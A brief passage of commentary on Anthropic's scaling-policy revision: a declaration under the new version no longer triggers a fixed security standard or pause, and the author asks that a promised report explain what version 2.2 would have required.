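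But the declaration required less of Anthropic than it might have under the old policy, since it no longer triggered a fixed security standard or a pause. In the filing Zinner quotes, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy and on new safety measures. That report will be more informative if it also explains what version 2.2 would have required.
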